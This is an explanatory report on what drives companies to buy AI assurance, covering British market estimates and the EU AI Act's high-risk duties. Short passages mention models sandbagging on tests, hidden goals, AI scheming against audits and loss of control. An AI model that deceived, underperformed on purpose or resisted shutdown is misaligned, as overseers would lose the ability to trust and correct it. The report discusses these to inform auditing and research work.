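# Regulation, liability, insurance and procurement as sources of demand for AI assurance

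## What is AI assurance, and why would a company pay for it?

AI assurance is the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system, or the company behind it, is as trustworthy as claimed. The word comes from accountancy, and the definition follows the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024). The work ranges from filling in a risk register to trying to provoke a chatbot into giving dangerous advice. Companies do some of it themselves and buy the rest from consultancies, testing firms, certification bodies and a small number of specialised research groups. They pay partly because a law requires it, a court might hold its absence against them, an insurer asks for it, or a customer will not sign a contract without it. Whether this spending also funds research into making advanced AI safe is an open question.

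### The basic terms

An evaluation is a test that measures what a model or system can do or tends to do. An audit is a broader, systematic check of a company, system or claim against stated criteria, based on evidence and ending in a reported conclusion. Certification adds a formal statement by an independent body that a product, service, organisation or person has met objective standards, according to the *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a catalogue from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

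For example, a technician might test a coffee pot by running it for an hour and recording the temperature of the handle. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, points out that testing does not include attestation, so someone still has to decide whether the temperature is acceptable and vouch for that decision. The primer also uses a coffee pot to warn that a standard meant to ensure electrical safety does not achieve its purpose if it covers the cord but not the heating element, however carefully the laboratory applies it.

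Who does the checking also matters. The Standards Portal's *Conformity Assessment* sets out the usual terms: the supplier is the first party, the customer is the second, and a body independent of both is the third. The maker of the coffee pot does a first-party check when it tests the pot in its own laboratory, and a hotel chain does a second-party check when it tries out a few before ordering a thousand. An outside laboratory such as Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on many electrical goods, is a third party, with no stake in the sale. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, infer from this example that manufacturers will pay for such a mark voluntarily if people avoid products without one.

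AI assurance involves the same three parties. A developer tests its model before release, a bank tries the model on its own loan files, and an outside group examines it for both. The developer's staff know the system best but have the most reason to want a good result. Outsiders are more believable but see less. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists lack of access to information about the systems as one of four barriers to third-party assurance. Outsiders are also not always independent, because the developer often chooses and pays its own auditor. This arrangement, known as "auditee pays", gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy.

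Writers don't agree on how to use the term "assurance". Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, treat audits as backward-looking and somewhat punitive, and reserve "assurance" for work that continues throughout a system's life and aims to improve it. Other writers call both kinds of work auditing.

### Where the demand comes from

Regulation, liability, insurance and procurement create most of the demand for AI assurance that comes from outside the company. They differ in who asks for the assurance and who uses the results.

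| Pressure | Who imposes the demand | Who pays | Who does the work | Who relies on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Lawmakers and regulators | The company that builds or uses the system | Its own staff, consultants or an outside assessor | The regulator, on the public's behalf |
| Liability | People who could sue, and the courts | The company that might be sued | Its own staff, lawyers and outside testers | A judge or jury, after the harm |
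| Insurance | The insurer | The policyholder, directly or through the premium | The insurer's assessors or an outside firm | The insurer, when it sets price and terms |
| Procurement | The customer | The seller, who may recover it in the price | The seller's staff, the customer or an outside assessor | The customer's purchasing department |

In practice, regulation, liability, insurance and procurement overlap as sources of demand. Brundage and colleagues describe this in European product safety, where one set of tests serves regulators, retailers and insurers. A manufacturer needs the CE mark to sell many kinds of goods in Europe, retailers ask for the documents behind the mark, and insurers use the same evidence to price their cover.

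With AI, the sequence might start with a legislature requiring developers of some class of system to test it. Courts could then use the requirement as a standard for what a careful company does, so a developer that skipped the tests would be easier to sue. The developer's insurer, which would have to pay the damages, would want to see the results before quoting a price. A hospital thinking of buying the system would ask for the same results, because it has its own patients, lawyers and insurer to worry about. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to work in roughly this way, providing a record, made before any harm, that a company took reasonable care and giving businesses further down the supply chain a reason to prefer an audited model. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on tracing blame for harm done by AI, goes further and predicts that insurers will act as private regulators,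 auditing AI systems themselves and refusing cover, or charging prohibitive premiums, for designs that are demonstrably unsafe.

There are precedents for the insurance link. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes how owners of commercial buildings responded to rising premiums by, among other things, putting on new roofs. Roofs are an easier case than AI, though, because insurers have long records of storm damage to buildings but only short records of AI failures.

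A company may see no reason to pay for assurance. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, concedes that many decisions still depend on price, convenience, speed or brand. Kim and colleagues asked six practitioners about a third-party assurance method the researchers had designed. One, a lawyer at a large car company, could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to it, and the researchers concluded that the incentives do not currently exist. The sample was small and recruited through personal contacts and referrals, but all six work in the field. The economic analysis behind DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) suggests that most companies that do use assurance want to limit damage to their reputation, and may not see how it could help with other risks.

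### What the money buys

It helps to divide the work into four kinds: documentation, process certification, testing of a product's behaviour, and alignment research.

Documentation is the written record of what a system is for, how the company built it and what risks it found. The best-known example among leading developers is the system card, a report they publish with a new model to describe its properties and risks. A system card may include test results, but writing it is a separate job from running the tests, and a company can do one well and the other badly.

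Process certification shows that a company has certain procedures in place. For example, a company might pay a certification body to confirm that it manages its AI work in line with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard. A certified company can still sell a badly biased product, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation's procedures for responsible and fair development, while other standards cover how to measure bias and how much of it is acceptable. The UK government makes this distinction when it sorts the standards relevant to a bias audit, a statistical test of whether outcomes differ between demographic groups.

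Reviewing procedures can still reveal problems that a benchmark would miss. Kim and colleagues tried their method on two systems by interviewing eleven people who had led, built or used them. They collected no data on how the models performed, but they learned why one of the systems, a tool for tagging business documents, never went into service. Its builders had not properly consulted the intended users and ended up, as one builder put it, "building something that no one was asking for".

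Testing a product's behaviour means running the system and measuring its outputs. Suppose a hiring tool puts forward 300 of 1,000 male applicants and 200 of 1,000 equally qualified female applicants. The auditor would report selection rates of 30% and 20%, which means women get through at two thirds the rate of men. Tests of the most capable general models cover other risks, such as whether a model can help with a cyberattack or tends to deceive its users. According to Brundage and colleagues, British and American government institutes found safety problems in models before release, and the developers dealt with them.

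Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. In one line of this work, researchers train a model to pursue a goal that its ordinary answers do not reveal, then give it to colleagues who do not know the goal and see which methods uncover it. Alignment research produces methods and findings about which ones fail, and these results apply to future models.

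A good test of today's product may add nothing to alignment research. It measures how one version of one system behaves under set conditions. If a hiring tool fails, the company can move a threshold, drop an input or withdraw the tool, all without understanding why training sometimes produces aims that the developer did not intend. If the tool passes, the company has what it paid for and stops. A pass is also weaker evidence than it looks. Brundage and colleagues note that the worst behaviour testers find sets only a lower bound on the worst the system could do, and that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. They also note that sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, can spoil a result. Working out how to detect sandbagging is alignment research, unlike running an existing test on a new model.

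Testing and research overlap in places. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method reduces deception needs a test for deception, and a commercial tester may have built one. Testing also contributes to research when someone has the time, access and money to investigate the cause of a bad result.

DSIT found two main groups of products on the British market. One is advice, training and procedural help, and the other is technical tools for assessing systems. Documentation, process work and testing fit easily into those groups, but alignment research does not. However, the study counted only commercial suppliers, so it left out the universities and non-profit organisations where some alignment research takes place.

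### The buyer's rule

A company that cares only about its own accounts buys assurance while the penalties and losses it avoids, plus the sales it gains, exceed the cost. As an inequality:

P + L + S > C

P is the expected saving in penalties. L is the expected saving in other losses, such as damages, higher premiums and the cost of accidents. S is the profit from sales that the company would otherwise miss. C is the full cost of the assurance work, including staff time and delay.

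Suppose an audit of the hiring tool costs $100,000. It lowers the chance of a $2 million fine from 3% to 1%, an expected saving of $40,000. It also saves an expected $30,000 in legal claims and wins customers worth $50,000 in profit. The benefits total $120,000, which is more than the audit costs, so the company buys it. If customers stop asking for the audit, the benefits fall to $70,000 and the company doesn't buy it.

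Uncertainty can tip the balance. Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment with a standard formula:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

Here RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) the average expected return, σ(X) the spread of possible returns, and λ the company's dislike of uncertainty. Narrowing the spread is valuable in itself, so a cautious company may buy assurance even when P + L + S falls a little short of C. This effect shrinks in a boom, because λ is low when enthusiasm is widespread.

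Tomei and colleagues add that E(X) covers the company's private returns and leaves out externalities, meaning costs that fall on other people, unless someone deliberately includes them. The buyer's rule has the same gap. Suppose the hiring tool also costs rejected applicants $500,000 in lost wages, and they never learn that the company used software to reject them. They cannot sue over something they do not know about, and they cannot take their business elsewhere because they are not customers. The $500,000 is therefore not included in P, L or S, and it does not change the company's decision.

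The gap is widest for the harms that most concern alignment researchers. If people lost control of an AI system and could no longer direct, correct or shut it down, many of the victims would have had no dealings with its developer, and the damage could exceed any sum a court could collect. Some developers also sell little to businesses, so they face little pressure from business customers. Lawmakers can fill part of the gap by raising P. Brundage and colleagues see mandatory audits as a hedge against harms that the market does not price, but warn that a mandate could burden companies without making anyone safer.

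A company may also have little reason to pay for high-quality assurance, because it will look for the cheapest kind that the regulator, court, insurer or customer accepts. If a $30,000 certificate satisfies them as well as a $300,000 programme of tests, the company gains nothing by spending the extra $270,000.

### Research or paperwork

Spending on assurance may reach alignment research, or it may stop at documents, process certificates and bias tests. Tomei and colleagues are optimistic that market incentives to reduce risk can unlock funding for safety research. This is plausible because, as models become more capable, the people relying on them will want more confidence than present methods can give. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and judge the upper two not yet feasible. They expect that auditors will eventually have to plan for AI systems able to scheme against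 the audit. Nobody can responsibly sign off on such a system without better science, so a client who needs the sign-off has a reason to pay for that research.

Pessimists can start from the same inequality. A certificate is quick to obtain and easy for a purchasing department to compare. Research may fail, and when it succeeds competitors can often use the findings for free. Kim and colleagues worry that companies will use assurance for performative compliance, and Brundage and colleagues worry that audits will turn into box-ticking. To reach their upper assurance levels, Brundage and colleagues want funding for cryptographic proofs, records of how companies use computing power, and tools that detect when a system has changed. Most of this would help outsiders check a developer's claims, but little of it would teach the developer how to make a model behave as intended.

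Much therefore depends on what the final recipient of the assurance will accept as evidence. Regulators, judges, underwriters and purchasing managers are unlikely to accept the same things.

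## How much is spent on AI assurance, and on what?

The best-documented estimate of the market for AI assurance covers only Britain. DSIT published it in November 2024, drawing on several pieces of research. Economists estimated the size of the market. Another team surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries online and interviewed 30 senior leaders from finance, recruitment and self-driving vehicles. *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (Houghton and King, 2024) summarises the survey and interviews. A third team ran focus groups with 35 members of the public.

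Economists counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK. These firms employed an estimated 12,572 people on the work and generated £1.01 billion of gross value added.

### What the £1.01 billion counts

GVA is the value of what a firm produces minus the cost of the goods and services it buys from others, which is roughly its wages plus its profits. If a testing firm bills its clients £1 million and spends £300,000 on cloud computing and contractors, it adds £700,000 of GVA, although its clients have spent £1 million on assurance. Customers therefore spend more than the headline GVA figure. Economists like the measure because it avoids counting the same pound twice when one firm subcontracts to another.

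Neighbouring industries give a rough idea of how far sales exceed GVA. British cyber security firms generated about £9.1 billion of GVA on £14.7 billion of revenue, or 62%, according to the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026). For AI companies in 2024 the ratio was 49%, based on figures in the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*. If assurance firms fall in the same range, they had sales of roughly £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion a year. This is only a guide to spending, because it leaves out the assurance that companies do in-house.

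The total depends heavily on which firms the economists included. Only 84 of the 524 specialise in AI assurance. The others are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms that also do other work, and 33 companies that use AI and assure it themselves. The specialists account for £0.36 billion of the GVA, so including the other firms nearly triples the GVA, while multiplying the number of firms by six. Developers probably account for most of the increase in GVA, since they and the specialists together employ 96% of the workforce. The 215 diversified firms and in-house adopters employ only about 500 people in total.

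Other counts are also larger because they include firms that do other work. Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security* found 66 firms offering cyber security for AI in the UK, of which only 14 did nothing else. The UK government's 2025 roadmap gives both 524 companies and 161 "UK-based assurance firms". It attributes the smaller number to the 2024 research but does not explain the difference.

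The £1.01 billion includes developers, who are both important customers for assurance and the largest group of suppliers. DSIT suggests that this may be because they can see how their models were built. Some of the total may therefore be the wages of engineers testing their own employer's product. The specialists' £0.36 billion is a better starting point for estimating the size of the independent market, though it leaves out diversified firms that also act as third parties.

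DSIT does not divide the money between advice, technical tools and other products, so we can't tell from its study how much went on testing and how much on paperwork. It cites research by British regulators in which larger providers tended to offer audits of a system's whole lifecycle with tailored recommendations, while smaller providers tended to offer more hands-off audits of governance. Since most of the specialists are small, a good share of their work may concern procedures rather than the behaviour of AI systems, but this is a guess from two loose findings.

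The estimate is also getting old. In September 2026 techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, still used the 2024 figures in *One year on*. The GVA of the whole British AI sector doubled between 2023 and 2024, so the assurance market is probably larger now. Researchers have measured the cyber security sector repeatedly since 2018, but there is no similar series of measurements for AI assurance.

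Comparable totals for other countries are hard to find. DSIT reports that Britain's market is larger relative to economic activity than those of the US, Germany and France. The American market may still be larger in absolute terms, since the American economy is about eight times the size of Britain's.

### Forecasts for 2035

DSIT's study forecast that the market could reach £6.53 billion of GVA by 2035. Ten months later, the government's roadmap raised the figure to over £18.8 billion. Given a market of £1.01 billion in 2024, the first forecast implies growth of about 18% a year and the second about 30%.

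The two forecasts rest on different assumptions. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, a summary by the consultancy that did the original analysis, explains that the £6.53 billion assumes growth continues at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the market's problems persist. The £18.8 billion applies only if the "barriers to widespread AI adoption" are removed. DSIT describes assurance as a derivative product, meaning that companies buy more of it as they use more AI, so faster adoption is the most likely explanation for the higher forecast. However, the roadmap gives no method for its number, so readers cannot tell how much extra adoption it assumes or whether the definition of assurance also changed.

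An even larger forecast uses a much wider definition. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) counts "AI assurance technologies", which include products for alignment, security and authentication as well as auditing. The Social Market Foundation, the think tank that published the paper, forecasts a global market of $276 billion by 2030 and says Britain could gain over £18 billion a year by then. The British figure does not corroborate the roadmap's similar one, because the two have different dates and cover different products. The global figure is larger than the $184 billion that some studies cited by DSIT gave for the entire AI industry in 2024.

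All these forecasts deserve caution. DSIT supports its case for growth with a prediction that the UK's AI market will exceed $1 trillion by 2035, around thirty times the revenue of British AI companies in 2024. An assurance forecast that depends on such a prediction reflects ambition more than measurement.

### What buyers know

DSIT's survey asked business leaders which kinds of assurance they were familiar with.

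| Kind of assurance | What it involves | Familiar with it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Listing what could go wrong and how serious it would be | 98% |
| Performance testing | Measuring how well a system does its job | 94% |
| Compliance audit | Checking a company or system against rules | 94% |
| Bias audit | Comparing outcomes between demographic groups | 62% |
| Conformity assessment | Showing that a product meets set requirements | 61% |
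| Model card | A short standard description of a model, its uses and its limits | 37% |
| Red teaming | Attacking or provoking a system to find out how it fails | 35% |

Business leaders were most familiar with the kinds of work found in any industry, and less familiar with methods that address failures particular to AI. Red teaming, which can uncover dangerous behaviour that a risk assessment missed, was the least familiar, and buyers who have never heard of it are unlikely to ask suppliers for it.

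The survey measured familiarity rather than spending, and a company may know what a compliance audit is without having paid for one. Leaders in financial services preferred to talk about "risk management" or "governance", so some of their spending on assurance may be budgeted under those names.

Many companies were also unsure what the law required of them. Only 44% of respondents felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing British regulation, and 43% of firms felt they had a limited understanding of the regulatory approach both in Britain and abroad.

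### Reputation as a motive

DSIT found that most users of assurance want to protect their reputation, but it gives no percentage. In terms of the buyer's rule, these companies are thinking mainly about lost sales and other losses rather than fines.

A company that buys assurance for its reputation will want something that outsiders can see and understand. People in DSIT's focus groups decided whether to trust a technology using shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth and certification marks, and wanted more detail only for high-risk uses. For a lower-risk product, a certificate may therefore protect a company's reputation about as well as months of testing. Participants also said they would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer, which gives companies a reason to hire outsiders.

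Reputation is a poor guide to which risks deserve attention. Participants worried mostly about physical and psychological harm, job losses and the loss of human contact. DSIT concluded that businesses cannot clearly tell from consumers' buying decisions how important it is to deal with different risks.

When DSIT published the study, the government had announced binding requirements for the companies developing the most powerful AI but had not yet introduced them. Companies had little law specific to AI to comply with, so it isn't surprising that they gave other reasons for buying assurance. The study therefore can't show that law has little effect on demand.

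There are signs that law was already affecting demand for assurance. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of British regulators, points out that its members can already investigate firms over how their AI systems operate. DSIT reports that DRCF research found more British customers looking to foreign laws, such as the EU AI Act and New York City's bias audit law, when they sought assurance. The specialists' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where firms are heavily regulated and used to paying for checks. Legal and reputational risks also overlap, because a company caught breaking a rule usually gets bad publicity as well as a fine.

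### Why companies buy less than they might

DSIT estimates that customers might spend £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion more on AI assurance than the market's current turnover. The top of that range is nearly five times the bottom, so the size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Frontier Economics attributes the gap to four market failures: one side of a deal knowing more than the other, benefits going to people who do not pay, uncertainty about the AI market, and a failure to coordinate.

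Customers struggle to tell good assurance from bad. The government's roadmap reports that none of the existing certificates in AI assurance skills comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. It also cites a World Privacy Forum study suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes assurance work as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Customers who can't judge quality have little reason to pay extra for it, so good suppliers find it hard to charge enough to cover the cost of careful testing.

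The government's response is to build an AI assurance profession with a code of ethics and an agreed set of skills. According to techUK, a consortium was still working on both a year after the roadmap.

The roadmap also finds that market incentives to invest in new assurance methods are weak. The government has set aside £11 million for methods that address the risks of highly capable AI, about 1% of the market's annual GVA. It is stepping in because it does not expect customers to fund enough new methods themselves, which suggests that ordinary demand is unlikely to pay for enough of this research.

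Defence and security should be a promising market, because mistakes can kill people or send an innocent person to prison, and official policy already calls for assurance. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 interviews with government representatives and suppliers. It found demand for assurance, partly because buyers wanted to check whether AI products performed as advertised. Interviewees also found the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI useful for starting conversations about assurance, though it lacked detail.

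Much of this demand never led to purchases. Some officials saw assurance as "box-ticking", and others assumed that any system they bought had already been assured. Buyers often lacked the knowledge to specify what they needed, and procurement was slow. One interviewee warned that buying AI models the way the military buys tanks would produce "one model a decade".

Even organisations that took assurance seriously did not always buy it. One part of the intelligence community built up its own checks and uses outside tools only for certain specialist tasks. Security agencies had adopted AI early, when there were hardly any outside suppliers. Other organisations kept the work in-house to avoid spending time vetting a new supplier. The police had less expertise and outsourced tests of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company. According to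 Karner and colleagues, suppliers concentrate on the most advanced AI, while defence customers need checks on a much wider range of systems.

Private companies have similar reasons to keep assurance in-house. The sceptical car-company lawyer whom Kim and colleagues interviewed said that internal teams often know both the business and the AI system better than an outsider would. Time and money also put people off. The pressure to check an AI system can also be weaker than the pressure to adopt one. In the case of the document-tagging tool that Kim and colleagues studied, the company went ahead with little evidence that the project was technically feasible, because managers were eager to show they were doing something with AI.

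Kim and colleagues suggest assessing projects at the planning stage, when problems are cheaper to fix. They also propose research into whether regularly publishing assurance reports would pressure companies through their reputation and customers. If DSIT is right about why companies buy assurance, publication could work, but it would also give companies a reason to choose assessors who write flattering reports.

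In September 2026, techUK said demand for AI assurance was accelerating, with investors asking for evidence of assurance, insurers considering it in their decisions and procurement teams writing AI governance into contracts. It gave no figures, and its members include firms that sell assurance services. But IANS Research's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), a survey published the month before, found that only 16% of organisations used red teaming and other adversarial testing designed for AI. About 71% had not done any adversarial testing of their AI systems, and 37% said it wasn't currently a priority.

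## What do the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems make companies buy?

A law can create demand for assurance among companies that would not otherwise pay for it. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems. These are systems with a listed sensitive use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and systems that serve as safety parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. Most of the work falls on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and less on the deployer, the company or public body that uses it.

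The high-risk duties do not apply yet, although the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models do. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products, so a company that pays for this work today is preparing early.

### What providers have to do

The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the provider's current duties. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system, and Article 17 for the company that provides it.

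| Article | Duty | Work that satisfies it | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Listing foreseeable risks, reducing them and testing the system | Documentation and testing |
| 10 | Data governance | Recording where data came from and checking it for gaps and bias | Documentation and testing |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Compiling a file on the system's design, data, tests and risks | Documentation |
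| 12 | Record-keeping | Building automatic logs into the product | Engineering |
| 13 | Information for deployers | Writing instructions that give accuracy figures and known limits | Documentation |
| 14 | Human oversight | Designing controls that let a person override or stop the system | Engineering, with some testing |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Measuring errors, trying attacks and fixing weaknesses | Testing and engineering |
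| 17 | Quality management | Writing and following procedures for all of the above | Process work |

Article 9 requires the provider to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, take measures against them, and repeat the process as evidence comes in from users. The provider must test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance, since the Act does not supply the thresholds. The remaining risk need only be "judged to be acceptable", usually by the provider. Article 9 also covers only risks that better design or better information can reasonably reduce. It therefore excludes problems that nobody knows how to fix, which removes the most obvious way for risk management to lead to research.

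Under Article 10, the data used to train and test the system should be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider has to look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps against them. This work overlaps with a bias audit, but Article 10 sets no pass mark.

The technical file under Article 11 has nine headings, which include the main design choices, the computing power used, the origin of the data, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. A provider needs real test results to fill in the file honestly, so even the most bureaucratic of the duties leads to some testing. The provider keeps the file for ten years. The logs under Article 12 are kept for at least six months, but may be more useful than the file for working out why a system failed.

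Article 13 requires providers to give customers some of this information. The instructions have to state how accurate the system is, what could make it less accurate and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people.

Article 14 comes closest to addressing loss of control. It requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and halt it with a "stop" button or similar. For most products on the high-risk list, this is an ordinary design problem. Software that ranks job applicants is easy to switch off, though getting a busy recruiter to disagree with it is much harder. Providers can meet the duty without studying whether a far more capable system would resist being switched off.

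Article 15 may create more demand for technical testing. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and, where appropriate, protection against attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data. Few organisations do this kind of testing now, so enforcement could bring in many new customers. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage new benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. This creates a small opportunity for research, but providers don't have to fund any of it.

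Article 17 requires a quality management system with 13 parts, including design control, data management, incident reporting and a list of who is responsible for what. Banks and other financial institutions can meet most of this requirement through the governance rules they already follow, so their extra spending may be small.

None of these duties requires alignment research, but they can help research findings spread, because Article 8 requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. If a better test becomes common practice, regulators can expect providers to use it, though someone else has to pay to develop it.

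### What deployers have to do

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent staff, monitor the system and keep its logs. They must also tell the provider and the authorities about serious incidents. Employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and deployers of the listed systems must tell people when AI helps make decisions about them. Most of these duties take staff time and training and involve little outside assurance.

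Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. In the assessment, they describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They then send a completed template to the regulator.

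The assessment is a document that a deployer can complete without running any tests. It could still reveal problems that the provider cannot see, since the same credit model may be harmless at one bank and harmful at another with different customers. However, deployers may reuse earlier assessments in similar cases and refer to their existing data protection assessments. The EU's AI Office is also to develop a questionnaire, with an automated tool, to simplify the process. This will save deployers money and reduce demand for consultants.

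### Who checks the provider's work

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider needs a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU state, carries out some of these assessments. Under Article 43, the provider carries out most of the others itself.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
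| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometric systems, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric systems, where it has not, or where the standards do not exist | A notified body |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product specifies, which may be a notified body |

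Under the procedure known as internal control, the provider assesses its own system without outside involvement. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical file against the requirements, and checks that its design process and its plans for monitoring the product match the file.

A notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file, can get full access to the training and test data, and can demand further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it runs its own. It can inspect the trained model only when every other reasonable method has failed. After approval, it carries out periodic audits. The provider chooses the notified body, as under other "auditee pays" arrangements. To limit shopping around, a provider must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, and notified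 bodies must tell each other about refusals.

Seven of the eight areas on the Act's list of sensitive uses create no compulsory work for outside assessors. Biometrics can, but notified bodies don't get all of that work, because a public authority does the assessment instead when police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system. The Commission is also to handle compulsory outside assessments of the systems that the AI Office supervises.

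Regulated products offer assurance providers more work, but not in every case. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties, clarifies that adding a high-risk AI system to a product does not by itself force the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product's own law allows self-assessment for manufacturers that follow harmonised standards, they can still self-assess, provided they also apply standards or official specifications covering all the AI requirements.

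The Commission could enlarge the market without a new Act. Article 43 lets it extend assessment by notified bodies to the other seven areas, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The second consideration is circular, because assessors have little reason to build capacity for work that the law does not yet require.

Providers can still hire outside assessors voluntarily, and some may want a second opinion before signing a declaration that makes them responsible for compliance. But the Act gives them no reason to choose a demanding assessor over a cheap one.

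### The missing standards

Terms such as "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently representative" data don't specify how much work a provider must do. Harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are meant to settle this. The Commission checks that a standard accurately reflects the law before citing it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A system that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers.

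The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. A Council of the EU timeline gives the revised deadline as August 2026, the month when the first high-risk duties were originally due to begin. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC, the two standards bodies responsible, decided to save time by skipping the final vote on a draft if the consultation on it went well. They would leave any comments for the next edition, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

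The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer way to show compliance, especially with Article 17. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, dates its entry into force to 14 October 2026. Other standards are further behind. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the draft cybersecurity standard went out for consultation in May 2026 and is planned for publication in January 2027.

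The order in which standards become available affects what companies buy. A provider can already buy a standard for organising its procedures, and consultants can sell help with following it. It must wait longer for agreed ways to measure some properties of its product. Until then, process work is easier to specify and price than testing.

Article 43 requires providers of biometric systems to use notified bodies while harmonised standards are missing. Once a full set exists, providers that apply it can assess their own systems, so finishing the standards could shrink the compulsory market for outside assessment.

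The people who write the standards strongly influence how much assurance is enough. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for a more open process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission can write its own specifications if the standards arrive late or neglect fundamental rights.

### A worked example

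Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The Act lists systems that filter applications and evaluate candidates as high-risk. It exempts tools that pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts systems that profile people. Scoring candidates on their personal qualities is profiling, so the company cannot use the exemption.

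The company starts a risk register, noting that the software might rank women lower than equally qualified men and that recruiters might read only the first ten names. Before testing, it decides that women must get through at a rate at least 80% of that for men. In the test the ratio is two thirds, as with the hiring tool in the first section, so the software fails. The company finds that it trained the software on past hiring decisions that favoured men, changes the training data and tests again. If it had set the threshold at 60%, the first version would have passed. A regulator could later object that 60% was inappropriate, but nobody outside the company has to approve the threshold before the software goes on sale.

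Checking for racial bias is harder, because data on ethnicity has special legal protection. The company may use it only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It must also restrict access to the data, delete it afterwards and keep it from "other parties". On a plain reading, the company could not simply hand the data to an independent auditor, which favours testing in-house.

The company then completes its technical file, adds logs and a way for recruiters to override the ranking, and writes instructions that state how accurate the software is. It sets up a quality management system, perhaps following EN 18286. Next it carries out the three steps of internal control and signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the company issues it under its sole responsibility. Finally, it adds a digital CE mark and registers the software in an EU database. If it later makes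 a substantial change not planned for in the original assessment, it must assess the software again.

Employers that use the software also have to tell applicants so and assign someone to oversee the rankings. A city council using the same product needs a fundamental rights impact assessment as well, which an ordinary private employer does not need.

The sequence includes useful testing, and the second version of the software treats women better than the first. No stage requires a third party.

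### What compliance costs

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that, for an average high-risk system costing about €170,000, meeting the requirements would cost roughly €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), an article on a trade news site, attributes to the Commission a range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems.

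Quality management can cost far more. The study supporting the impact assessment, led by Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. This cost is largely fixed, so a company with ten high-risk products could spread the set-up cost at €19,300 to €33,000 each, while a start-up with one product would bear it all. If the estimate is roughly right, a small newcomer's largest bill will be for procedures rather than product tests.

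Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the study in 2021 to argue that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Renda and two colleagues replied that he had misread the study, because their highest estimates applied to companies that were not already doing any of the required work, and only a minority of AI systems would count as high-risk.

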